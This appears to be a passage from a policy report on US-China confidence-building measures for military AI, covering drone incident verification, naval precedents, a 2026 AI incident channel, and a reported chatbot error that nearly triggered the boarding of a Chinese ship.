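A state that attacked on purpose could blame a software fault. To deter others, a state could also falsely claim that its drones fire back automatically. The other side would struggle to check either claim. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) lists what observers can verify, such as a drone's position, movements, markings and broadcasts. Observers cannot readily tell whether a person is controlling the drone or when it has orders to shoot.

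Secrecy also makes it hard for an honest state to prove that an incident involving its drone was an accident. The most convincing evidence would be the drone's logs and software, which the state least wants to show. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that such disclosures could help a rival make its own AI more reliable. The state would welcome that in peacetime, when a rival's faulty drone might hit a friendly ship, but not in a war.

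States may also break the rules when following them puts them at a disadvantage. Before the First World War, the law required warships to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew. Submarines could not do this without surfacing and exposing themselves, so they ended up sinking ships without warning. The 1972 agreement did reduce the number and severity of collisions between the American and Soviet navies, although Soviet warships were still shouldering American ones in the 1980s. Agreements between the United States and China have not stopped dangerous encounters at sea. CNAS concludes that measures like these can help states that want to avoid a clash, but cannot stop a state that wants one.

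#### What governments have done by 2026

There is no public sign that any government has adopted the proposal. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the proposal was feasible. In spring 2026, Horowitz still presented it as a possibility.

The closest step came that September, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which give the channel one sentence each. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification. In November, US Treasury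 Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That principle does not oblige either side to report a failure.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, based on existing U.S.-China talks about military safety at sea. Regular meetings would make it easier to raise a small incident before it became a crisis.

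A reported near miss shows how awkward such a call could be. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article, retells a CNN story based on four sources. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment.

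If American troops had boarded the ship, a channel would have let Washington explain the mistake quickly. Once the analyst had stopped the operation, Washington had much less reason to call. It would have had to tell China that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship based on a chatbot's output, which China might otherwise never have found out. Huxiu reports that in late September the two governments had not agreed on who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. If each decides for itself, near misses like this one will probably stay secret.
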